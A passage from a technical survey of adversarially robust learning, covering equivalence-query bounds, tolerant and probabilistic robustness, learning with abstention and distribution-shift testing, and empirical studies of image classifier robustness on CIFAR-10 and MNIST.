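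When the inputs are real numbers and the adversary can move them by a Euclidean distance of up to ρ, the VC dimension of the robust loss is at most of order n³. The number of examples needed is therefore still polynomial, but the number of queries needed has no finite bound. This already happens with thresholds on the real line. If the learner's cut-off differs from the true one, some point lies between them, and the oracle can return it as a counterexample. Each answer can narrow the range containing the true cut-off, but no finite number of answers is guaranteed to find it exactly. For this reason, thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is 1.

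Such a sequence of counterexamples requires ever more decimal places, so Gourdeau and colleagues limit the adversary's precision to some τ > 0. The adversary may use an altered input z only if the whole ball of radius τ around z lies within its reach, and the hypothesis and the target are each constant on that ball and disagree with each other there.

For thresholds on the interval from 0 to B, the Littlestone dimension then falls to log₂(B/τ) − 1, rounded down. With B = 1, it is 8 for τ = 0.001 and 18 for τ = 0.000001. For halfspaces in n dimensions, the perceptron, a classical online algorithm, limits the number of queries to m·B²/τ² if all altered inputs have length at most B. With B = 10 and τ = 0.1, this is 10,000 queries per example. Making the adversary ten times as precise adds three or four to the Littlestone dimension for thresholds, but multiplies the query bound for halfspaces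 by 100.

The restriction is reasonable only for functions that are constant on small regions. On bit strings, every parity of at least one bit takes both values on every ball of radius 1. Under the restriction, an adversary with τ = 1 could therefore never attack a parity, and the robust problem would be no harder than ordinary learning.

An earlier version of the 2022 paper claimed that halfspaces need only finitely many queries if the data keep a margin from the target's boundary. Gourdeau and colleagues later published an erratum showing that this fails when the inputs are −1 and 1, the label changes at 0, and ρ = 3/2. The data keep a margin of 1, but the adversary can reach the boundary from both inputs, so there is again no limit on the number of counterexamples. The corrected theorem also requires a margin around every altered input. Under that condition, the target never changes label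 within the adversary's reach, so exact risk and constant risk coincide.

### Adversarial training as an imperfect oracle

Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that using an equivalence oracle can be viewed as a form of adversarial training, a common defence against evasion attacks. In adversarial training, a program searches near each training input for an altered version that the current model gets wrong, adds it to the training data and updates the model. The learner for conjunctions similarly alternates between hypotheses and counterexamples.

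An equivalence oracle differs from adversarial training mainly in how the altered input is labeled. The oracle gives the target's label for that input, whereas adversarial training usually assumes that the original's label still applies. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that this practice puts wrong labels into the training data, because altering an input can change its meaning. The paper links these errors to robust overfitting, in which a model's robust accuracy on new data falls as training continues.

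In the five-bit example, adversarial training would never change the initial hypothesis. Both training examples have label 0, so it would search within two flips of each for a string on which the hypothesis outputs 1. The hypothesis requires all five bits to be 1, so the only such string is 11111, which is four flips away from each example. Adversarial training would therefore find no errors, although the hypothesis makes an exact error near both examples. All the useful counterexamples have a different label from the original input, and adversarial training assumes that nearby strings have the same label.

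If the target is stable around every input that can occur, then the assumed labels are correct and the training examples already determine every label the learner needs. Adversarial training can still save computation by finding the errors, but it adds no information about the target. The search may miss an error, so a failed attack does not prove that the hypothesis is correct on the whole ball.

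The perfect attack oracle, which Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro introduced for constant risk, is a closer theoretical match. It returns an altered input on which the hypothesis's prediction differs from the original input's label. This helps a learner that does not know the perturbation map or cannot search the ball itself. The number of queries their 2021 algorithm needs is the Littlestone dimension times a factor exponential in the VC dimension d and the dual VC dimension d*.

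The algorithm of Lange and Vasilyan also makes queries near the inputs, but it queries its own hypothesis, so the learner needs no outside help to answer them. The answers show where the hypothesis is unstable, but not whether it is correct.

A human expert could correct the labels in adversarial training by examining each altered input. The expert would then be answering local membership queries, and the lower bound for conjunctions still holds when the learner can make such queries. To answer an equivalence query, the expert would have to find an error in the ball or establish that there is none, which is much harder than labelling a single input.

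Equivalence queries are more realistic when the target is a program. Researchers have used membership and equivalence queries to extract automata, which are simple state machines, from recurrent neural networks and to verify networks with binary weights. An algorithm can compare the hypothesis with such a target on many altered inputs, and when it finds a disagreement, the target's output is the correct label.

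## Which weaker goals can be met with fewer assumptions?

A learner that cannot query the target can still succeed at a weaker goal. Tolerance and probabilistic robustness both use constant risk but require less than full robustness. Abstention and distribution-shift testing score each answer against the target's label for the input the learner actually receives, as exact risk does, but let the learner decline to answer.

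### Tolerance: comparison with a slightly larger budget

In practice, nobody knows exactly how large an alteration can be before it changes the true label. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, therefore question the value of coming arbitrarily close to the best risk for a budget that someone chose somewhat arbitrarily. They test the learner with budget ρ but compare it with the best function in the class under the larger budget (1 + γ)ρ. Write R_ρ(h) for the constant risk of h with budget ρ, and R*_s for the lowest constant risk in the class with budget s. A tolerant learner must satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

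R_ρ(h) ≤ R*_(1+γ)ρ + ε.

Their first algorithm follows a method common in practice, which randomly perturbs the training inputs, runs an ordinary learner on them, and smooths the result by giving each point the majority label of its surroundings. In n dimensions, its bound on the number of examples grows like (1 + 1/γ) raised to a power proportional to n. If the power is exactly n, this is about 26 billion for γ = 0.1 and n = 10. A second algorithm is more complicated, but its bound is linear in n.

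Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, found a much simpler method with a similar bound. When some function in the class has constant risk 0 under the larger budget, the learner runs RERM once with that budget to obtain a function h. It then labels each point z by a majority vote of h over the ball of radius γρ around z. The proof shows that only finitely many points in each ball matter:

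1. Suppose the smoothed function mislabels a point z within ρ of a test input x. Then h is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z.
2. This small ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)ρ around x and fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^n of its volume. So h is wrong on at least half of that fraction of the larger ball.
3. By standard VC theory, the larger ball contains a finite set of k points that includes a mistake of every function in the class with this many mistakes. The smoothed function is therefore robust at x whenever h is right on those k points.
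4. For balls of k points, RERM needs about d·log k/ε examples, and log k is about log d + n·log(1 + 1/γ).

The learner does not have to find the k points, which appear only in the proof.

Smoothing is necessary because a proper learner can still fail. Ashtiani and colleagues prove this for a class of VC dimension 1, with Euclidean balls and any tolerance up to a chosen limit. The earlier class with 100 weak spots per function shows why. If the 300 inputs are far enough apart, the best function has no weak spot near any input that occurs, even within the larger radius, so the larger radius doesn't help a proper learner choose between the functions. Smoothing solves the problem because a weak spot is a single point, which doesn't affect a majority vote over a ball.

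Proper learning succeeds for classes without such isolated points. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) extends tolerance to perturbation sets of any shape by adding every point within distance γ of the set. With this tolerance, a simple modification of RERM learns "regular" classes from a number of examples polynomial in d and n. Halfspaces are regular because every point lies in a small ball on its own side of the boundary. Regularity resembles the limit on the adversary's precision in the theory of equivalence queries, which also rules out errors at isolated points.

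A comparison of bounds in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* shows that tolerance no longer reduces the number of examples needed. Without tolerance, the bagging learners match the sample bound for ordinary learning. With γ = 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions, the tolerant bound is about 2,400 times larger, ignoring constants and smaller logarithms. Tolerance does reduce training time, because the tolerant learner calls RERM once, while a learner without tolerance may need d* calls. The tolerant learner's output is also close to a function in the class, but each prediction requires a vote over many nearby points.

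The larger budget can also make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose the input is −1 with label 0 or 1 with label 1, each with probability 1/2, and ρ = 0.95. A threshold at 0 has constant risk 0. With γ = 0.1, the comparison budget is 1.045, so the balls around the two inputs overlap and every function has constant risk at least 1/2 at this budget. The tolerant guarantee is then no better than 1/2 + ε, while bagging guarantees ε.

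### Probabilistic robustness: right on most alterations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, require the classifier to be right on most altered inputs instead of all of them. Their definition uses a probability distribution over the alterations, such as the uniform distribution on a ball, and a tolerated fraction β. For a test input x with label y, let q(x) be the probability that h gives a randomly altered version of x a label other than y. The risk is the probability that q(x) exceeds β. This relaxes constant risk, because y is the label of the original input.

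Robey and colleagues proved that this change can reduce the number of examples needed. For every β₀ between 0 and 1/2, they found a class that needs on the order of log(1/β₀) examples when β = 0, but only a constant number when β is between β₀ and 1 − β₀.

The weak-spot class helps explain the logarithm. If each weak spot is replaced with a tiny region, the mistakes have positive probability. Each ball must hold separate regions for about 10⁸¹ functions, so each region can fill no more than about 10⁻⁸¹ of the ball. If β is larger than that fraction, every function in the class has risk 0 on the 300 inputs, and the learner needs no examples. If β = 0, a proper learner with 100 examples fails as before. Making a proper learner fail with more examples takes exponentially more functions and therefore exponentially smaller regions.

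This jump depends on a class built for a particular β₀. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) show in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that allowing some mistakes does not always help. For every β below 1, they construct a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under this risk. If β is 1%, for example, every function in the class is already wrong on 1% of the ball around each relevant input, so even a tiny additional region of mistakes exceeds the limit and the original difficulty returns.

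The sharp cut-off at β causes this problem, and a comparison with a stricter standard avoids it. Raman and colleagues use the graded loss min(q/β, 1), which rises steadily from 0 to 1 as q rises from 0 to β. The graded loss is never smaller than the probabilistic loss, which is 1 only when q exceeds β, and never larger than the worst-case loss, which is 1 whenever a single alteration causes a mistake. Since q is an average of ordinary errors, the graded loss on a sample is close to its true value for every function in the class at once. They conclude that a single run of RERM achieves a probabilistic risk at most ε above the lowest constant risk in the class, with about

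d/(β²ε²)

examples, up to logarithmic factors and a term for δ. This learner is proper, and the guarantee holds for any fixed distribution over the alterations. Reducing β from 10% to 1% takes about a hundred times as many examples.

Robey and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of its range. The table gives the percentage of test images that each classifier classified correctly.

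| Training method | Unaltered image | At least 99% of random alterations | Attack that searches for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 84.4 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

Their method keeps nearly all of the ordinary accuracy and does best against random alterations, but it offers almost no protection against an attacker.

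The difference between resisting most alterations and resisting all of them is especially large in high dimensions. Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs and the adversary can move a point by a distance of up to 1. The adversary can move the point the full distance straight towards the boundary, but 99% of random alterations within that distance move it less than 0.024 towards the boundary. Robey and colleagues proved that, for a mixture of two Gaussians in dimension n, the loss of accuracy from requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any fixed tolerated failure rate β above 0, while the loss from requiring full robustness does not shrink. Probabilistic robustness is a reasonable goal against random noise, but a poor substitute for full robustness when someone is looking for the rare alteration that works.

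### Abstention: permission to decline

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, put no limit on how far the test inputs may differ from the training data. Their learner receives n labelled examples from a distribution D and n unlabelled test inputs from another distribution Q, which an adversary may choose. It outputs a hypothesis h and a set S of inputs on which it is willing to answer. Both of the following must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

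- **Few errors on test inputs:** P[x is in S and h(x) ≠ c(x)] ≤ ε, with x drawn from Q.
- **Few refusals on ordinary inputs:** P[x is not in S] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D.

This is called PQ learning, after the original names of the two distributions. The target c stays the same, so, as under exact risk, an answer on an altered input is an error exactly when it differs from the target's label for that input. But the guarantee covers only the altered inputs that Q produces, whereas a guarantee on exact risk covers every alteration the adversary could have made.

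Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, uses ERM to find a function h that fits the training examples. It then looks for another function in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it refuses to answer wherever the two disagree and searches again among the remaining test inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

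The target is always one of the candidates in this search, so if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs it still answers, the search would find a disagreement at least that large and continue. The learner rarely refuses ordinary inputs because it never refuses a training example, and fresh inputs from D behave similarly.

In the earlier example, every training example is 10000 with label 0. If the adversary turns every test input into 11000, the search finds whichever of the two candidate conjunctions ERM did not choose. The two conjunctions label 11000 differently, so Rejectron refuses 11000 but still answers 0 on 10000.

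The learner must see the unlabelled test inputs before it chooses S. Otherwise, an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it throughout the test set. Refusing wherever functions that fit the training data disagree would be too cautious. If the targets are intervals on the real line and all the training labels are 0, a tiny interval with label 1 could lie at any unseen point, so the learner would refuse nearly every new input. A learner that sees the test inputs only has to refuse regions that contain many of them and no training examples.

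Learning with refusals needs more examples than ordinary learning. For a class with d = 10, a learner given a million labelled examples and a million test inputs is guaranteed, with 99% confidence, to refuse at most 3.4% of ordinary inputs and misclassify at most 6.8% of test inputs. In general, both rates fall in proportion to √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no learner can do better for every class.

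A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the target gives label 1 to only one of 100 rare inputs, each with probability 1/10,000 under D, and Q is uniform over these 100 inputs. A sample of 10,000 examples misses the input with label 1 about 37% of the time, along with about 36 of the others. The learner can then answer 0 on all the missing inputs, for an error of 1% under Q, or refuse them, which adds about 0.37 percentage points to its refusal rate under D. Ordinary learning of the same class has an error on the order of 0.01%.

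The learner can make fewer errors by refusing to classify more inputs. For an error rate of order ε on test inputs, the refusal rate on ordinary inputs is about d/(nε), ignoring logarithms. If d/n = 0.0001, both rates can be around 1%, or the error rate can be around 0.1% with a refusal rate around 10%.

Neither rate bounds how often the learner refuses altered inputs. The refusal rate under Q is at most the rate under D plus the total variation distance between D and Q, which is 1 if they have no inputs in common. An adversary who alters every input may therefore make the learner refuse all of them. If the adversary alters only part of the test set, a second theorem limits refusals on the rest, even when the adversary knows the training data and h.

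### Testing for a change in the distribution

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning) in 2024. The learner receives the same two kinds of data, but it accepts or rejects the whole test set instead of refusing individual points. It either reports that the distribution has changed or accepts and outputs a hypothesis whose error against the target is at most ε under Q. If D and Q are the same, it must accept with high probability.

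This requirement leaves the learner free to reject after a harmless change. An adversary who alters a small part of the test set may cause the learner to reject all of it, while a PQ learner would still answer on most of the unaltered inputs. Researchers first accepted this coarser decision to get faster algorithms. Rejectron relies on ERM, which is computationally hard even for some simple classes. TDS algorithms for classes such as halfspaces run efficiently without ERM if the training distribution is well behaved, such as uniform on bit strings. They assume nothing about the test distribution.

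A PQ learner easily becomes a TDS learner by reporting a change whenever it refuses too many test inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved the converse for learners that work for every training distribution:

1. If the TDS learner accepts, its hypothesis already has a small error, and no refusals are necessary.
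2. If it rejects, it has distinguished a set of m test inputs from m training inputs. Exchanging the inputs one at a time turns one set into the other, so at least one exchange must noticeably change the chance of acceptance. This provides a weak test that distinguishes single inputs with an advantage of order 1/m.
3. Repeated use of such tests divides the input space into regions. In some, the TDS learner accepts, and its hypothesis supplies the answers. In others, nearly all the probability comes from the test distribution, and the new learner refuses. In the rest, test inputs are so rare that any answer will do.

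The reduction runs in polynomial time, so the two tasks are equally hard up to polynomial factors. It also gave the first hardness results for distribution-free TDS learning of halfspaces, even when the data keep a margin from the boundary. An efficient algorithm for this task would also learn DNF formulas (conjunctions joined by "or"), which Klivans and colleagues describe as a long-standing open problem. The obstacle is running time, because Rejectron needs only a polynomial number of examples.

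Membership queries remove the obstacle for halfspaces. Before receiving any test inputs, Klivans and colleagues' learner uses queries to estimate the direction of the boundary. It then answers only on inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that the remaining uncertainty cannot change the label. If too few training inputs are that far away, the learner first applies a linear transformation to spread them out. It repeats this on the inputs not yet covered, until those inputs make up at most a fraction ε of the training distribution.

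With high probability, this learner is right wherever it answers, so an adversary with any budget can make it refuse to answer but can't make it answer wrongly. Without the option to refuse, a learner for halfspaces on real numbers could need an unlimited number of equivalence queries to locate the boundary exactly.

### Do these goals avoid the two-function argument?

The impossibility proof for exact risk uses two possible targets that agree on the training data but differ on an altered input. Tolerance, which compares the learner with the best function under a larger budget, does not help under exact risk. The target has exact risk 0 for every budget, so the requirement stays just as strict. Tolerance does work with constant risk, but the impossibility argument already fails there.

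Probabilistic robustness also changes the question by using constant risk, but the argument would not apply to an exact version of it in some cases. Suppose all the probability is on the 100-bit string whose first bit is 1 and whose other bits are 0, and ρ = 1. Suppose also that there are two possible targets, one that outputs 1 exactly when bits 1 and 2 are both 1, and one that does so exactly when bits 1 and 3 are both 1. For either target, always answering 0 is wrong on only one of the 101 strings in the ball, so it succeeds if β is 1%.

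For parities, the same relaxation can fail. Suppose all the probability is on the string of zeros, and the target is either the parity of all 100 bits or the parity of none, which is always 0. The two targets agree on the string of zeros but disagree on all 100 of its neighbours. Every hypothesis is therefore wrong on at least 50 of these 101 strings for one of the two targets, so the relaxation doesn't help for any β below 49%.

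Abstention and testing avoid the argument while keeping the target's labels as the standard. The proof assumes that the hypothesis labels every string 0 or 1, so a learner that may abstain does not have to choose between the two targets. It still cannot discover the missing label, so an adversary who can no longer cause errors may cause abstentions instead. Replacing errors with abstentions is an improvement if a radiologist reads the scans the system leaves unlabeled, but it is much less useful if the system has to act on every input immediately.

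## Do real data meet the conditions under which robust learning is possible?

Most of the evidence comes from image classification. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the adversary can usually change each one by up to a budget ρ, so the distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel. On CIFAR-10, the standard budget is 8/255 (about 0.031). Human judgement serves as the target, because nobody can write down the true labelling function for photographs.

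### How far apart are images with different labels?

A classifier can have constant risk 0 only if inputs with different labels are more than 2ρ apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested this condition on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of the categories of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs). For every training image and every test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label.

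| Dataset | Budget ρ | Gap needed (2ρ) | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues excluded a few bad images from the comparison. For instance, they removed a duplicated pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image from SVHN's 73,257 training images.

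Every gap in the table is larger than 2ρ, so the function that gives each point the label of the nearest class has constant risk 0 on these images. An altered image is at most ρ from its own class and therefore more than ρ from every other. Yang and colleagues also built neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, to show that networks can represent such functions. They conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is not inherent in these tasks.

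The gaps are much less informative about exact risk. In the three-bit example, inputs with different labels were also far enough apart, but the target changed label in the empty space between them. Researchers have to ask people to label altered images to rule this out for images.

A finite dataset also cannot show that the gap holds for the whole distribution. None of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 was within 2ρ of a training image with another label, so with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.03% of all images are that close to one. But an image might be close to a differently labelled image that is not in the training set.

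In high dimensions, the classes in a sample can easily be far apart even when the classes in the underlying distribution touch. Suppose inputs are uniform on a cube with 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the label depends only on whether the first coordinate is above 1/2. The two classes touch, so every classifier has a constant risk of at least 6% for ρ = 0.031. Yet in a sample of 50,000, the smallest distance between inputs with different labels is almost certainly above 0.9. Real images are far from uniform, so the gaps measured in real datasets are stronger evidence of separation than they would be in this example. However, Yang and colleagues accept that to conclude anything about the distribution, one must assume that the datasets represent it well.

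Even a true gap would show only that a robust classifier exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a family of distributions in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learner can always find a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy. Yet every learner's robust accuracy is below 51% on average. The sign of one feature always equals the label, but a small alteration can change the sign. A robust classifier therefore has to use an unknown function of the other features, and the sample contains too little information to identify that function. The theorem is compatible with the bagging results because it allows so many functions that the VC dimension is large compared with the sample size.

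### Alterations that change the true label

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small alterations that change how people label an image but not how a robust model labels it. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit while keeping the change within the allowed size. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people gave the digit the same new label.

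| Budget ρ | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The program did even better when it could change a few pixels by any amount. It succeeded on 55% of the digits, and when it succeeded, it had changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

For a budget of 0.3, MNIST resembles the three-bit example. Training images with different labels are at least 0.737 apart, more than the required 0.6, but the ball around at least a fifth of the digits contains an image to which people give a different label. A function with constant risk 0 on these images would label many of the altered digits differently from people.

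Tramèr and colleagues found such a disagreement in a model with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the test images, no alteration of up to 0.4 could change the model's correct answer, so its constant risk was at most 13%. On the digits altered by hand, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time, which implies an exact risk of roughly 88% or more. The guarantee was correct, but it covered balls in which the true label changes.

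Another robust model, Binary-ABS, agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits but on only 8% of the digits that the program had successfully relabelled with a budget of 0.4. An ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of those relabelled digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large version of MNIST might not contain such digits, because its makers straightened and centred the images. If so, Binary-ABS and human judgement are a real counterpart to the two functions in the impossibility proof, and more random examples would not reveal the difference between them.

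A budget of 0.4 is large because it can turn black into mid-grey. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied the much smaller standard budget on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled these altered images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

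The other 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The rest showed no clear object.

On average, people gave the original label to about 64% of the 2,629 images. If they had also been right about every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%. This suggests the target's constant risk against itself is about 10%. Any classifier's constant and exact risks can differ by at most that amount, so a network with a constant risk of 26% would have an exact risk between 16% and 36%. But the estimate is based on three people's labels, and the attack was designed to fool the network. An attack designed to change human judgements might succeed more often, which would widen the range.

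Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. They then fitted formulas that, for perfect-quality images, reduce to

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images. The constant E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while their best network took just over 10²¹. They conclude that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark.

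The agreement between the two 90% figures suggests a limit but does not prove one. The formula extrapolates from one type of network across almost nine orders of magnitude. The gaps Yang and colleagues measured also suggest that there are functions with a lower constant risk. Such a function would have to keep the original label on altered images where people see something else, so it would be a better classifier only under the constant definition.

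More recent work studies human agreement on larger images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines four networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and finds that robust networks do not necessarily categorize images as humans do.

### How concentrated are images?

According to the concentration theorems, an imperfect classifier has errors near almost every input if the data are sufficiently concentrated. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether real data are this concentrated by searching for a counterexample, a set of images with a given probability that grows as little as possible when expanded by ρ. A classifier could err exactly on this set, so concentration cannot force the exact risk above the probability of the expanded set.

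One study covered dense clusters of images with rectangular boxes and used everything outside the boxes as the error set. On CIFAR-10, one such set contained 5.9% of the test images, and expanding it by the standard perturbation budget raised this to only 18.1%. An adversarially trained network from 2018 had an ordinary error of 12.7% and a robust error of 53.0%. Another set contained 14.2% of the images, slightly more than the network's ordinary error, and grew to 29.2%. Concentration can thus explain at most about 15 of the 40 percentage points that the attack added to the network's error.

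On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the robust error was 8.3% for the best set found and 10.7% for a trained network. Concentration could therefore explain most of the network's vulnerability, although a better search might find a set that grows less.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found better sets by using halfspaces, such as the set of the darkest 5% of images. Darkening every pixel by 8/255 lowers an image's average brightness by only about 3% of the full range, so an adversary can move only slightly brighter images into this set. With halfspaces, the estimated best possible robustness on CIFAR-10 rose from about 82% to above 93%. A classifier with an ordinary error of about 5% could then have an exact risk below 7%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of image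 classifiers' vulnerability.

Neither study produced a classifier with these errors, and a trained network may misclassify very different images. For example, the search ignores the labels, but networks probably make more errors on images that are hard to label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that labels are essential for understanding the limits of robustness. The measurements also pool all the classes, so they do not directly test the condition in Dohmatob's theorem, which concerns each class separately.

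### The gap between training and test accuracy

Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones. In 2020 experiments by Yang and colleagues, standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of about 93% on the training images but only 44% on the test images. With two other robust training methods, the gap was between 36 and 48 percentage points. The gap was at most about 8 points on Restricted ImageNet and 3 on MNIST.

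Training for longer can even reduce robust accuracy on new images, an effect called robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues reported in 2020. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) notes that this happens while the training loss keeps decreasing and ordinary accuracy remains stable.

Hanneke and Shaeiri contrast these gaps with their theorem that robust learning is no harder than ordinary learning in the worst case. The two findings are compatible because a large network's VC dimension far exceeds the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so the theorem's bound gives no useful guarantee there.

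Yang and colleagues reduced the gap with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. For one method, the gap fell from 43 to 26 points, and robust test accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. For standard adversarial training, the gap fell by about 6 points, but test accuracy did not improve.

Huang and colleagues consider generated images arguably the most effective remedy so far. Researchers train a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise, on the original training set and use its output as additional examples. A network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained entirely on generated images reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%. However, generated images are not independent draws from the data distribution, so the theorems about random examples do not directly apply to them.

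A classifier can have a small gap without being robust. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) compares two methods on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories, using 50,000 generated images for each. The newer method reduced the gap from 14.3 to 2.5 points, but its robust test accuracy was only 36.2%, which suggests it also failed on many attacked training images.

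Extra data also helps less as the training set grows. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys networks whose output, by design, can change only slowly with the input, which makes their resistance to attacks provable. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set raises their provable robust accuracy by about 5%, so each further gain of this size takes twice as much data as the last.

### The best robust accuracy in late 2026

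RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defences using AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The robust accuracy it reports is an estimate of one minus the constant risk. Apart from sampling error, this estimate can only be too high, because AutoAttack may miss mistakes that a stronger attack would find.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has 75.28% robust accuracy at the standard budget and 93.6% ordinary accuracy. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. On average, the robust models in this category have ordinary accuracy 7.6 points lower than comparable networks without adversarial training.

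In November 2026, *DIGN*, which uses noise to disrupt attacks, reached 76.11% under AutoAttack. This may not be comparable with the leaderboard figure. Huang and colleagues explain that RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness at test time, because attacks tailored to such a defence often break it.

Robust accuracy has risen only slightly since 2024, when Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%. The best classifiers still fail on about a quarter of attacked images, partly because some of those images are invalid. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the test set, their network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49%, and estimated human robust accuracy rose to 96.46%.

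### How well the assumptions fit images and text

The bagging theorems are most useful when the class contains a function with low constant risk. For images, the measured gaps make this plausible at the usual budgets, but a class rich enough to contain such a function may have too large a VC dimension for the available data. The condition under which the two risks coincide roughly holds for most CIFAR-10 images, judging by the small human study, but fails for many MNIST digits at the budgets that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

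The log-Lipschitz assumption, which makes efficient learning possible under exact risk for some classes, fits images badly. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in all 60,000 training images. If each pixel is either black or white, α must be at least about 20,000, and the theorems' bounds on the number of examples grow as a high power of α. The concentration theorems, however, allow much more robustness on CIFAR-10 than current classifiers achieve.

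Text has no agreed distance between inputs, so researchers cannot make the same measurements on it. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to a film review can reverse its label, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and leave the label the same.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that this difficulty is general. They call a distance aligned with the labels if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. Given such a distance and one labelled example from each class, a learner could classify every input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

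Hanneke and Shaeiri mention adversarial prompts and jailbreaks, which are attacks on language models, as newer forms of the problem. Their theorem allows any known set of alterations, such as replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list, so it does not need a distance between inputs. But the guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewrites the sentence in some other way.
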